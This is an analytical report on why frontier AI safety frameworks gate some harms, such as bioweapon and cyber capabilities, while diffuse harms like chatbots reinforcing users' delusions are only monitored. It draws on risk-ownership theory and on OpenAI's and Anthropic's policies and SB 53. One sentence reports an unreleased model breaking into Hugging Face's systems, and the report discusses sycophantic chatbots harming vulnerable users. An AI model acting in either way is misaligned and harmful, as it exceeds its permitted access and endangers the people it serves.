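# Risk ownership and the choice of harms in AI safety frameworks

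## Harms, risks and the people who answer for them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, for managing those models' most serious risks. The best-known kind is the responsible scaling policy, which the AI company Anthropic first issued in 2023. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, lists twelve companies with a framework in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each framework names a few harms and links safeguards to them. Many other harms are covered by other policies or not covered at all.

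Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that can help a science student make a biological weapon crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices build such weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

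Now suppose that the same model deepens a user's delusion over weeks of conversation. Developers usually address that harm through a monitoring programme. OpenAI describes its work on users in distress as a mixture of model training, evaluations and monitoring systems. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also describes parental controls and a planned feature that will let adults name a trusted contact. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so its rules on when a model may be released do not cover mental health.

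### From a harm to a managed risk

Standards distinguish harm from risk, though everyday speech treats them as near-synonyms. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes is a hazard. If the user has a mental breakdown as a result, the breakdown is a harm. The risk is the probability of such breakdowns combined with their severity.

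Harms can occur without anyone noticing them, but someone has to identify a harm and assess the risk before anyone can manage it. Under the ISO/IEC guide, that person first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then each hazard that arises from them. Someone then has to estimate how probable and severe the harm is, compare the result with a level that society will tolerate, and reduce the risk if it is too high.

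Risk managers also assign each risk to a person, because even a good estimate doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A security textbook, Packt's *Risk owners and control owners*, warns that risks without an owner "may go unnoticed". This is practitioners' advice rather than a research finding, and it may not hold for AI.

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, has a companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, that defines risk differently. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the vocabulary unchanged, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and deals with the risks that organizations face. A company that uses this definition starts from its own objectives. Injury to a user counts as a risk if the company has made users' health an objective, or if a lawsuit would interfere with some other aim. A note in the vocabulary links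 objectives to the needs of interested parties, who can include anyone a decision affects, but in practice the organization decides whose needs are relevant. The same delusion can therefore be a serious risk by the safety guide's definition and a minor one in the company's own assessment.

### Risk owners and accountability

The ISO vocabulary defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Under ISO 31000, as summarised in The Art of Service's *ISO 31000:2018 5.4.3*, top management should identify the risk owners.

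*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI companies. Campos and colleagues work at SaferAI, which wants AI developers to borrow more from aviation and nuclear power. Their definition is narrower than ISO's: the owner is an individual inside the company, usually a senior manager, who is personally responsible for one risk. The company keeps a register of its risks, and each entry records the owner's name, the level of the risk, the signals to watch, the state of the safeguards and a plan of action. The framework also separates the owner's job from the chief risk officer's, because one person doing both would be checking their own work. The chief risk officer is an executive who runs the process and challenges other managers' decisions but does not make those decisions.

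This report uses "risk owner" in a sense close to ISO's, to mean a named person or body with both the duty and the authority to manage a particular risk. Someone who has the duty but lacks the authority can do little except take the blame, and authority alone leaves a person free to ignore the risk.

The ISO definition relies on the word accountability, which is hard to define. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and gave it a stricter meaning. He defines accountability as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a boss. The consequences can be formal, such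 as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman exposes a failure, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, because without them the actor is only volunteering information. By this test, a company that publishes a safety report is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone in particular can question the report and a bad answer may have consequences.

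He also describes what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what a large organization does that an outsider can rarely tell whom to blame. A chatbot's habit of flattery might come from the training data, from the people who rated its answers, or from a product team that wanted users to return. Naming a risk owner is a way to decide in advance who will be held responsible.

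### A hospital and a software flaw

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for its computer security, receives a notice that the maker of the hospital's pharmacy software has sent to its customers. A researcher found a flaw that lets outsiders log in without a password and reported it to the company. An hour after the notice arrives, the national cybersecurity agency repeats the warning.

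The CISO's duties are already written down. She has to find out which machines run the software. Under hospital policy, she has seven days to install the fix for a flaw this severe, or to take the machines off the network if the fix would stop the pharmacy from working. She reports to the chief executive the same day and to a committee of the board at its next meeting. If an intruder has reached patients' records, the law of this imaginary country gives the hospital three days to tell a regulator. If she misses the deadline and somebody breaks in, the committee can dismiss her, the regulator can fine the hospital, and patients can sue.

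Almost everything in this case existed before the flaw did: the CISO's office, the legal duty to notify, the channels that carried the warning, the standard that set a seven-day deadline for severe flaws, and the sanctions. Together these form an accountability infrastructure, meaning the arrangements that make someone answer for a kind of harm. None of it has anything to do with AI. If an AI model had found the flaw, the warning could have reached the CISO's office through the same channels.

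The man with the delusion has less protection. If his sister notices that a chatbot has been confirming his belief that the neighbours are spying on him, she can write to the company and call his doctor. The doctor answers for the man's care to a professional body and perhaps to a court. But the doctor has no authority over the chatbot and no duty towards its other users, and nobody has sent the doctor a notice about it.

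### Where an owner can sit

An inside owner works at the AI company, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest example. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees the policy's resources and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive decide whether an assessment of the company's risks is adequate, then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of those assessments, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

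This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, although the policy provides only for "appropriate and proportional corrective action" after breaches and specifies no penalty. The arrangement fits the SaferAI scheme less well. The officer looks after a whole policy rather than one risk, and both runs the process and makes decisions, which Campos and colleagues want to keep separate.

OpenAI has a comparable post, the Head of Preparedness. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025) reported that when chief executive Sam Altman advertised the job in December 2025, he mentioned both the effect of models on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws.

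A risk owner can also work at the organization that would suffer the harm. Examples are a hospital's chief information security officer and the person responsible for security at a critical infrastructure operator, which runs a service that a state has designated as essential, such as electricity, water or payments. These owners can repair their own systems and prepare for an attack, but they cannot stop an AI company from releasing a model.

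Finally, the state can own a risk. A public health agency owns the response to an epidemic, whatever started it. A regulator can go further and decide how much risk is tolerable. Campos and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows aircraft makers less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote in early 2025, no regulator had set a comparable figure for AI, and developers were implicitly setting their own tolerance through their choice of safeguards.

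Owners in the state and in the threatened organization are both outside owners, because they work neither for the AI developer nor for its evaluators. An outside owner who was there before a company wrote its policy might be the reason the policy covers weapons and not delusions, but an inside owner whose post the policy created cannot be. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy already contained the promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Inside owners are instead evidence of what happens to a harm once a company has put someone in charge of it.

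### What a safety framework contains

A typical framework starts from a risk domain, such as chemical and biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold within it. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for these weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

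Evaluations then show whether a model is near the threshold. According to METR, Anthropic measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, helped novices, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. The next component is safeguards, which consist of filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. The last component is governance, the rules about who decides and who checks. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, and that all twelve have deployment safeguards and some provision for accountability.

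A threshold is binding when release or continued use depends on a test result or a safeguard, an arrangement called gating. Campos and colleagues describe gating as a set of if-then rules. In their fictional example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in a certain hacking benchmark, the developer must reach a stated level of security, chosen to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage under 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, development stops until it can. Under OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it requires safeguards even during development.

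When a company monitors a harm, it measures the harm, reports it and tries to reduce it while the model stays available. This can do a great deal of good, and it may catch problems that no test before release would reveal. The company may also hold back a model because of what it finds through monitoring, but no rule commits it to do so.

Gates also differ in strength. Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that a careful developer who stops alone may let careless ones set the pace. The company still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for the lower weapons threshold. For harms short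 of catastrophe, the policy refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

The choice of harms now affects more than the companies that made it. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a harm spread thinly over many users can fall outside both this legal duty and the companies' voluntary commitments.

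There are three possible explanations for why AI safety frameworks set thresholds for some harms and not others. One is that a harm gets a threshold largely because it already has an owner, someone who must answer for it and can therefore demand warnings and pass on blame. Developers say they pick harms that are extremely severe and that they can test for before release, and leave the rest to other policies and institutions. A third explanation is that the frameworks reflect what states regard as threats to their security and what AI safety professionals were already worried about.

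## The view that a harm is counted when someone must answer for it

Sociologists were asking why some harms become public problems while others stay private long before any AI company wrote a safety framework. Their work provides most of the support for the view that a harm is counted when someone must answer for it, although they were writing about drunk drivers, asbestos and auditors.

### Owning a problem and having to solve it

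In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the American sociologist Joseph Gusfield studied drinking and driving. People die on the roads for many reasons, including the design of cars and the lack of late buses, but research and policy concentrated on drivers who had been drinking. Moore (2017) recounts in *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* that Gusfield described the result as a "drama of individualism" with a "killer drunk" at its centre. A researcher who accepts that picture will measure drivers' blood alcohol but is less likely to count the bars that have a car park and no bus stop.

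Gusfield distinguished three things that "responsibility" can mean. A group owns a problem if it has the power to make the public accept its account of what kind of problem it is. Whatever brought the harm about is causally responsible, and whoever has to do something about it is politically responsible. With a software flaw, a careless programmer may be the cause, security researchers describe and grade the flaw, and a hospital's CISO has to install the fix. With a user's delusion, a chatbot may be part of the cause and psychiatrists supply the diagnosis, but it is unclear who has to do anything about the chatbot.

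Being an owner in Gusfield's sense does not by itself make someone a risk owner, because a risk owner needs both a duty and the authority to carry it out. In practice the two roles tend to merge, because an office that must deal with a harm usually also designs the forms people use to report it.

Ownership of a problem can change while the facts stay much the same. *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem* treats the American alarm of the early 1980s as a change in how people interpreted accidents and in who owned the problem, rather than in the underlying statistics. An article hosted by The Communication Initiative credits the alarm to the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Drivers, claiming that hardly anyone identified drink-driving as a major social problem before the group arrived in early 1981. That is an exaggeration, since Gusfield's book, published the same year,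 analyses an existing body of research and policy.

The episode only partly supports the ownership view. Attention did follow when the mothers took ownership of the problem, but they had no legal duty to make roads safe and no authority over drivers, so publicity alone may explain the attention.

### How an injury becomes a complaint

An injury has to pass through several stages before it reaches an institution. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) calls these stages naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience was injurious. The paper's example is the shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only when the workers came to see their breathlessness as a problem.

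A worker moves on to blaming when he holds his employer or the maker of the insulation at fault, and to claiming when he asks one of them for a remedy. If the company refuses, offers less than he asked or stalls, he has a dispute, which a court or an agency can record.

Felstiner and colleagues say that most injuries never get that far, because people do not notice them, do not think anyone is at fault, or complain only to friends. People who blame themselves are especially likely to stay quiet, but an example can change their minds. After a Chicago television programme featured a woman who had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories, so searches that had already happened could now be counted.

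The man whose chatbot confirms that his neighbours are spying on him has particular difficulty naming his injury, because he thinks the chatbot is helping him. His sister may recognise the injury for him, but she then has to decide whether to blame the software, an illness he might have developed anyway, or herself for not calling sooner. A complaint form on the company's website is useful only to people who have both recognised an injury and blamed the software for it. Felstiner and colleagues similarly suspected that schemes to make courts more accessible would give further advantages to people who had already turned their injuries into disputes.

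Police forces, prosecutors and regulators may seek out disputes that bring their agency prestige or justify a bigger budget, and discourage ones that require skills the agency lacks. So giving a risk an owner can also narrow the range of harms that are counted. A cybersecurity agency, for example, has good reason to collect reports of intrusions but little use for reports of loneliness.

Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, objected that the boundaries between the three stages are indistinct, and that researchers have no hope of recording many of the injuries that victims do not perceive. Their objection matters for AI too, because a critic who says that safety frameworks neglect a large harm needs figures to show that it is large. Those figures are unlikely to exist if the harm has no owner.

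### Blame as a reason to notice a danger

Felstiner and colleagues described people discovering an injury before blaming someone for it. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought blame could also come first. They argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that no society can attend to every danger it faces, so its institutions select some, and that the selection helps people hold one another to account. They cited the Lele of what was then Zaire, who suffered from the usual tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. The Lele traced these misfortunes to wrongdoing, often by a powerful elder.

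The claim is about which real dangers a community talks about, not whether dangers such as lightning and bronchitis are real. In *Cultural theory and risk*, a review of the research that grew out of this approach, Tansey and O'Riordan (1999) judged it still valuable for understanding how groups interpret danger and come to trust or distrust the institutions that regulate it, though they thought its role needed reassessment. For AI, the support it offers is ambiguous. If institutions select dangers that fit their way of life, the institution doing the selecting could be a hospital's security office, but it could equally be the community of AI safety researchers.

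Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who wrote *Risk Society*, examined the opposite case, in which a harm is obvious but nobody can establish who is responsible. He called this organized irresponsibility. Maria Grazia Galantino, who argues that the idea remains useful, describes it as a pervasive kind of decision-making in which nobody can any longer attribute cause and guilt to an identifiable agent. One of Beck's examples was a glass factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt, whose lead and arsenic emissions fell on its neighbours. The case against it ran into difficulty because other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants, and each additional polluter reduced how much any one of them had to answer for.

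Bovens's problem of many hands arises inside one organization, while Beck's organized irresponsibility arises across a whole society. A chatbot that deepens a delusion raises both problems, because the user may also have an illness, have a difficult family and use other chatbots. According to Economic Sociology and Political Economy's *Ulrich Beck has died* (2015), Beck wanted to transform institutions, science and business so that a form of democratic accountability could replace organized irresponsibility. On his account, then, a harm can lack an owner because of how institutions divide responsibility, and they could divide it differently.

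### How organizations manage their own exposure

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offers a reason why a company would respond to an owner. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguished primary from secondary risk, using auditing as his example. The primary risk in an audit is that the client's accounts contain a serious misstatement. The secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argued that accountancy firms were putting increasing effort into the secondary risk, for instance by choosing their clients more carefully. He saw the same shift among other professions, insurers and governments.

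Reputation makes this kind of risk hard to contain. In 1995 Shell tried to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea. According to calculations, this was the least environmentally harmful option, but campaigners organised a boycott of Shell's petrol stations, notably in Germany, and the company lost money. Accountants usually judge whether something matters by its size. Power pointed out that this does not work for reputation, because the press and the courts can make a small fine very costly, and the organization cannot control whether they do.

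Companies respond by tightening their internal controls, which Power describes as a system for allocating responsibility. They assign each kind of risk to someone, who then has a reason to keep records showing that they followed the procedure. Some of this effort protects only the person keeping the records, rather than the public. Power's example is Britain's then-new money-laundering rules. The press expected accountants and lawyers to send the National Criminal Intelligence Service a large number of "defensive" reports to manage their own legal risk.

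An AI company in the same position would pay most attention to harms that others could blame it for. It would also have an incentive to produce documents about those harms, whether or not the documents made anyone safer. A harm's inclusion in a safety framework is therefore stronger evidence that the company feels answerable for it than that the public is well protected from it.

Power's lecture is an argument with examples, and he called its opening review of old accountancy magazines "impressionistic". He acknowledged that the primary and secondary risks may be the same thing for an organization whose main asset is its reputation, and an AI company with a famous product is close to that position. Power also reasoned that if anything can damage a reputation, organizations will end up trying to manage everything, but AI safety frameworks cover only a few harms. Fear of blame can explain so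 short a list only if some harms are much easier to blame on a company than others, and ownership is one possible reason why they would be. In a later essay, *Artefacts of risk management*, Power observed that people inside organizations sometimes resist one of these pressures, the demand for an auditable record, and sometimes succumb to it.

### Risk colonization

Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) make a closely similar distinction to Power's in their study of regulation, *A theory of risk colonization*. They separate societal risks, which threaten members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the organizations that regulate those dangers or the legitimacy of their rules and methods. They use "colonization" to mean the spread of risk through regulation as an organizing idea.

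The process starts when a regulator comes under pressure to be transparent, consistent and accountable. All regulators fail sometimes, because they lack money or information or because companies disobey them. Closer supervision creates a record of failures that might otherwise go unnoticed, and each record could embarrass the regulator. The regulator then starts to describe its work in terms of risk, which helps to protect it because an agency that speaks of probabilities has admitted in advance that some things will go wrong.

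In the second stage, the agency's efforts to protect itself change which dangers it notices or how it handles the ones it already regulates. The new procedures also create new ways to fail, which the agency then has to manage. Rothstein and colleagues describe this as a spiralling feedback loop.

Rothstein gave examples in a magazine article published by LSE (2006). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, developed a category called "societal concerns" for matters it considered well managed but that worried the public and threatened its reputation, such as children's activity centres. Some local authorities took down hanging flower baskets although no accident had occurred. Probation and child welfare services began to treat offenders and children as risks to manage once people held the services to account for failures. Rothstein concluded that risk management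 has grown more because of changes in how regulators can fail than because of changes in the dangers themselves.

Self-protection can still help the public. The same issue of the magazine summarises a talk about hospitals by Charles Vincent, a specialist in patient safety. Rising litigation in the 1970s and 1980s helped draw attention to injuries caused by medical care. Hospitals' risk management was at first almost entirely legal and financial, but it gradually took in clinical problems, and reviews of old patient records then revealed the underlying problem of patient safety. Hospitals had to answer for the harm before anyone had measured it properly, so this is probably the best historical precedent for the ownership view. However, much of the pressure came from patients' lawyers, who were not risk owners.

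An AI developer is not a regulator, but its safety framework is a set of rules that it publishes for itself. Once it promises a safeguard at a certain threshold, outsiders can notice when the safeguard is missing. Under this theory, the company therefore has a reason to include a harm if omitting it would look negligent, and a reason to leave it out if a public standard would mainly produce a record of failures. An owner such as a hospital or a public health agency could lead the company to include the harm, because the owner will object if it is omitted. If nobody is in a position to object, the company risks little by leaving the harm out.

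Rothstein conceded that the theory makes an idealised assumption that officials record and account for every gap. Real supervision is patchy, so he expected risk management to vary between fields. For AI, that would mean rules are most formal where outsiders look most closely.

### From an owner to a threshold

Together, these works suggest a mechanism with five steps, though none of their authors proposed it in this form.

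An owner first provides terms for describing the harm. A hospital's CISO and an AI company's engineers already share terms for a software flaw and its severity. Gusfield's view that owning a problem means having the power to define it supports this step, as does the idea of naming in Felstiner and colleagues. There is no equally settled term for what the chatbot did to the man with the delusion. A doctor may record his symptoms without mentioning the chatbot.

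Once a type of incident has a name, the owner of the risk can count cases of it. The history of patient safety supports this, as does the theory of risk colonization, which holds that closer scrutiny forces organizations to record failures they used to overlook. Developers can also use the records to design tests. If a security agency keeps a catalogue of real intrusions, for example, an evaluator can test whether a model can reproduce them.

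The owner then asks the developer for protection, which is what Felstiner and colleagues call claiming. An organization has advantages over an injured individual because it employs people whose job is to notice the injury, has lawyers, and does not usually blame itself out of shame. A power company that buys AI services can also put its request into a contract.

The fourth step is that the owner can receive a warning and act on it. If a developer finds that its new model is good at breaking into a certain kind of software, the people who run that software can install a fix before the model comes out. A warning about delusions has no comparable recipient, because no office can prepare every vulnerable user. The sociologists say least about this step. Power's defensive reports come closest to supporting it, because such reports can protect their sender. A developer that warns the right agency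 does something useful and can also say afterwards that it gave notice.

If harm follows anyway, the owner can blame the developer. An organization that has to explain a disaster to its own board or minister has a strong motive to blame somebody else. Douglas and Wildavsky argue that blame influences which dangers people notice, Beck that it fails when nobody can identify a culprit, and Power that organizations change their behaviour to avoid it. Power also notes in *The everyday life of risk management* that visible disasters generate public inquiries and blame, which makes it easier for the owner to blame the developer. A diffuse harm, spread over many people in small or separate instances, offers no single event for an inquiry to examine.

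The last step also affects the earlier ones, because a developer that expects blame has a reason to adopt the owner's vocabulary, collect the owner's figures and set a threshold before anyone asks for one. An owner may therefore influence a framework without contacting the company, which makes the mechanism plausible but hard to observe.

### The claim as made about AI

Applied to AI, the argument is usually about pressure in general. *The Other Half of AI Safety*, an essay from Personal AI Safety (May 2026), argues that AI labs measure what others have pressured them to measure. If so, a lab's published evaluations reflect pressure from its critics as well as the behavior of its models, and a missing measurement is poor evidence that a harm is rare.

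*AI's Next Safety Test* (D'Rosario, 2025), written for the Australian think tank Per Capita, makes a similar argument by comparing two harms. D'Rosario credits OpenAI with progress in how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, after work with more than 170 clinicians. He says that improvement is quick and measurable where corporate liability and public relations are at stake. He finds no such urgency about coercive control, in which an abuser monitors and restricts a partner's life. If a woman asks a chatbot how to leave safely, anyone who shares her device may be able to read the question in a sidebar. Many support sites for victims of domestic violence have a button that quickly hides the page, and D'Rosario argues that ChatGPT lacks one because of a policy choice, not a technical obstacle.

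The comparison is suggestive, but two cases cannot establish the cause. D'Rosario himself says that harm from coercive control is harder to quantify, which could instead explain the company's slower response. His example also complicates the idea of an owner. Domestic violence services have a vocabulary for the harm and a tested design for reducing it, but they seem to lack a way to make an AI company listen. If the ownership view is right, the first two steps of the mechanism achieve little without the other three.

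Newspapers, bereaved families and their lawyers can also put great pressure on a company without being risk owners. If lawsuits and headlines alone led a company to include a harm in its safety framework, that would be consistent with the essay's claim but would contradict the narrower claim about owners.

### Predictions that could fail

The most serious objection to the ownership view is that it can explain any list of harms after the fact. Almost every harm has some official with an interest in it. A supporter can explain why a framework covers biological weapons by pointing to public health agencies, and why it omits fraud by saying that banks and police forces were the wrong kind of owner or did not push hard enough.

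The remedy is to decide who counts as an owner before looking at the list. The owner must be external, and documents older than the framework must show that it already held that role. This rules out any office that a government created in response to the frameworks. With the definition fixed, three predictions follow from the view.

If this view is right, harms with owners should appear in the first versions of companies' frameworks, while harms without owners should appear later or never. The prediction fails if the first versions contain as many unowned harms as owned ones. It is also weakened if harms with long-established owners are routinely missing.

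If this view is right, owned harms should also get stricter treatment, with gating more common than monitoring. A simple count would mislead, because states tend to appoint someone to deal with the dangers that kill the most people, so owned harms will often be the most severe ones too. The fair comparison is between two harms of similar severity, only one of which has an owner. If companies gate both, ownership does not explain the stricter treatment.

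The third prediction is that a harm with no owner will enter the frameworks, or move from monitoring to gating, but only after it has an owner. This is the most informative of the three predictions because the harm itself may change little in the meantime. It fails if companies set a threshold before anyone outside them is answerable for the harm, or if an owner takes office and the frameworks still treat the harm the same way after several rounds of revision. Studies of what organizations do after they appoint a responsible officer offer a related test, although such officers usually work inside the organization.

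AI self-improvement, one of the abilities OpenAI's framework tracks, is a difficult case for the ownership view because no hospital, grid operator or public health agency has the job of managing that risk. A supporter of the view could look for an owner among the new government institutes that test AI models, but would have to show that the institute had both the duty and the authority before OpenAI wrote its rule. A simpler explanation, based on OpenAI's own criteria, is that the framework tracks self-improvement because the possible harm is extremely severe.

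## The developers' view that severity, testability and division of labour decide

Developers say they track AI self-improvement and leave out loneliness based on how severe each harm is, whether a test can anticipate it, and who else deals with it. In explaining this choice, they do not mention hospitals, grid operators or public health agencies.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Since April 2025, OpenAI has had five published criteria for deciding which model abilities to put in a "tracked category". The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI tests for tracked abilities before major releases and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

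A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the ability to a severe harm. It is measurable if evaluators can build or borrow tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm. It is severe if the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A harm is net new if the tools of 2021 would not have let the same kind of actor cause it on the same scale and at the same cost. The last criterion requires that, once the outcome has occurred, people feel the harm at once or no feasible remedy could avert it.

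Biological weapons easily meet all five criteria. The causal path is that a model could talk a novice through making a known pathogen. OpenAI tests for this with questions about five stages of producing such a weapon, from the first idea to release. An outbreak could kill thousands. A novice with only the tools of 2021 would probably have failed, and a virus can't be recalled once it is released.

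OpenAI says that its safety measures as a whole, which it calls its "safety stack", address many lesser harms, and that it made its criteria strict so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the criteria, it assigns persuasion, for example, to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

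OpenAI was already tracking biological and cyber risks when it published the criteria, so it could have written them to fit its existing list. But in April 2025 it removed persuasion, nuclear weapons and some kinds of autonomous behaviour from the list of tracked risks, so the criteria probably had some effect. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria but didn't say which one it failed.

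OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the decision in August, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, described preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 rules require OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The framework would not have required a similar pause for a model that worsened its users' delusions.

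OpenAI says the new approach will build on the existing framework and go beyond it. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed a new model under the same three tracked categories, so the 2025 criteria remain the best guide to which harms the company gates.

### Anthropic's plain meaning

Anthropic defines catastrophic risk without numbers, as the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons gives an idea of scale, because it concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

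Anthropic also says the policy is not meant to be comprehensive. It wants the document to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and it addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

A definition without numbers leaves room for judgement about dangers that nobody has measured, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that the company has misapplied the definition. The wording doesn't require a single event, so a slow breakdown of public institutions could count as "fundamental destabilization". In practice, the policy's thresholds concern weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research.

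### Catastrophe in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

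OpenAI therefore works with two definitions. In May 2026 it wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and European rules. That document refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of losses from a single incident, and leaves out the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold, thousands of casualties, but doesn't require that the harm come from one incident.

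New York's RAISE Act began with a different test. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, though the bill, like California's law, restricted the ways in which a model could cause it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended act largely adopts California's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

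They also explain that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials can check the companies' claims. The law's role in gathering evidence makes its narrow scope easier to defend, because legislators can start with rare disasters and a short list of harms, then lengthen the list when they know more. But a law built around single incidents will produce little evidence about harms that don't arise from single incidents, so its results may never justify lengthening the list.

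### A hundred people a week

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and every week seriously injures one in ten million of them, perhaps by worsening a delusion. That is 100 people a week, or about 5,200 a year.

Under SB 53 this is not a catastrophic risk. The yearly total of injuries is about a hundred times the statute's threshold of 50, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and each injury here is a separate incident with one victim. Even without the words "single incident", the statute would exclude this harm, because the chatbot hasn't helped with a weapon, evaded control or committed anything resembling a crime on the statute's list.

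It is less clear whether the harm meets OpenAI's criteria. If the company adds up the cases over a year, 5,200 grave injuries is "thousands of people", so the harm is severe. The harm is plausible by assumption. It is debatable whether it is net new. People had delusions and got bad advice long before 2021, but no earlier tool held private conversations with a billion people, and OpenAI's criterion takes scale into account.

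Measuring the harm directly before release would be impractical. If evaluators followed *n* randomly chosen users for a week, the chance of seeing no injury would be (1 − 0.0000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 30 million. They could instead write conversations designed to provoke the problem and count how often the chatbot endorses a delusional belief. This wouldn't give a precise injury rate, but the tests for biological weapons don't count deaths either. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's criterion is based on tests of what a model is *able* to do, while the danger here comes from what the chatbot tends to do with a vulnerable person.

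The last criterion is the clearest ground for exclusion. The harm is severe only if OpenAI adds the cases together, and that total is not irremediable, because OpenAI could retrain or withdraw the chatbot after the first hundred injuries, before the other 5,100 occur. Each person's injury may well be immediate and irremediable, but one injury is far below the bar for severity.

That is a reasonable basis for choosing monitoring over a gate, provided somebody notices the first few hundred cases. If 2,000 of the billion users would suffer the same kind of injury in an ordinary week for unrelated reasons, chance alone would typically move that figure up or down by about 45, the square root of 2,000. A hundred extra cases in one week might be mistaken for chance variation, though a few months of complete records would leave little doubt that the increase was real.

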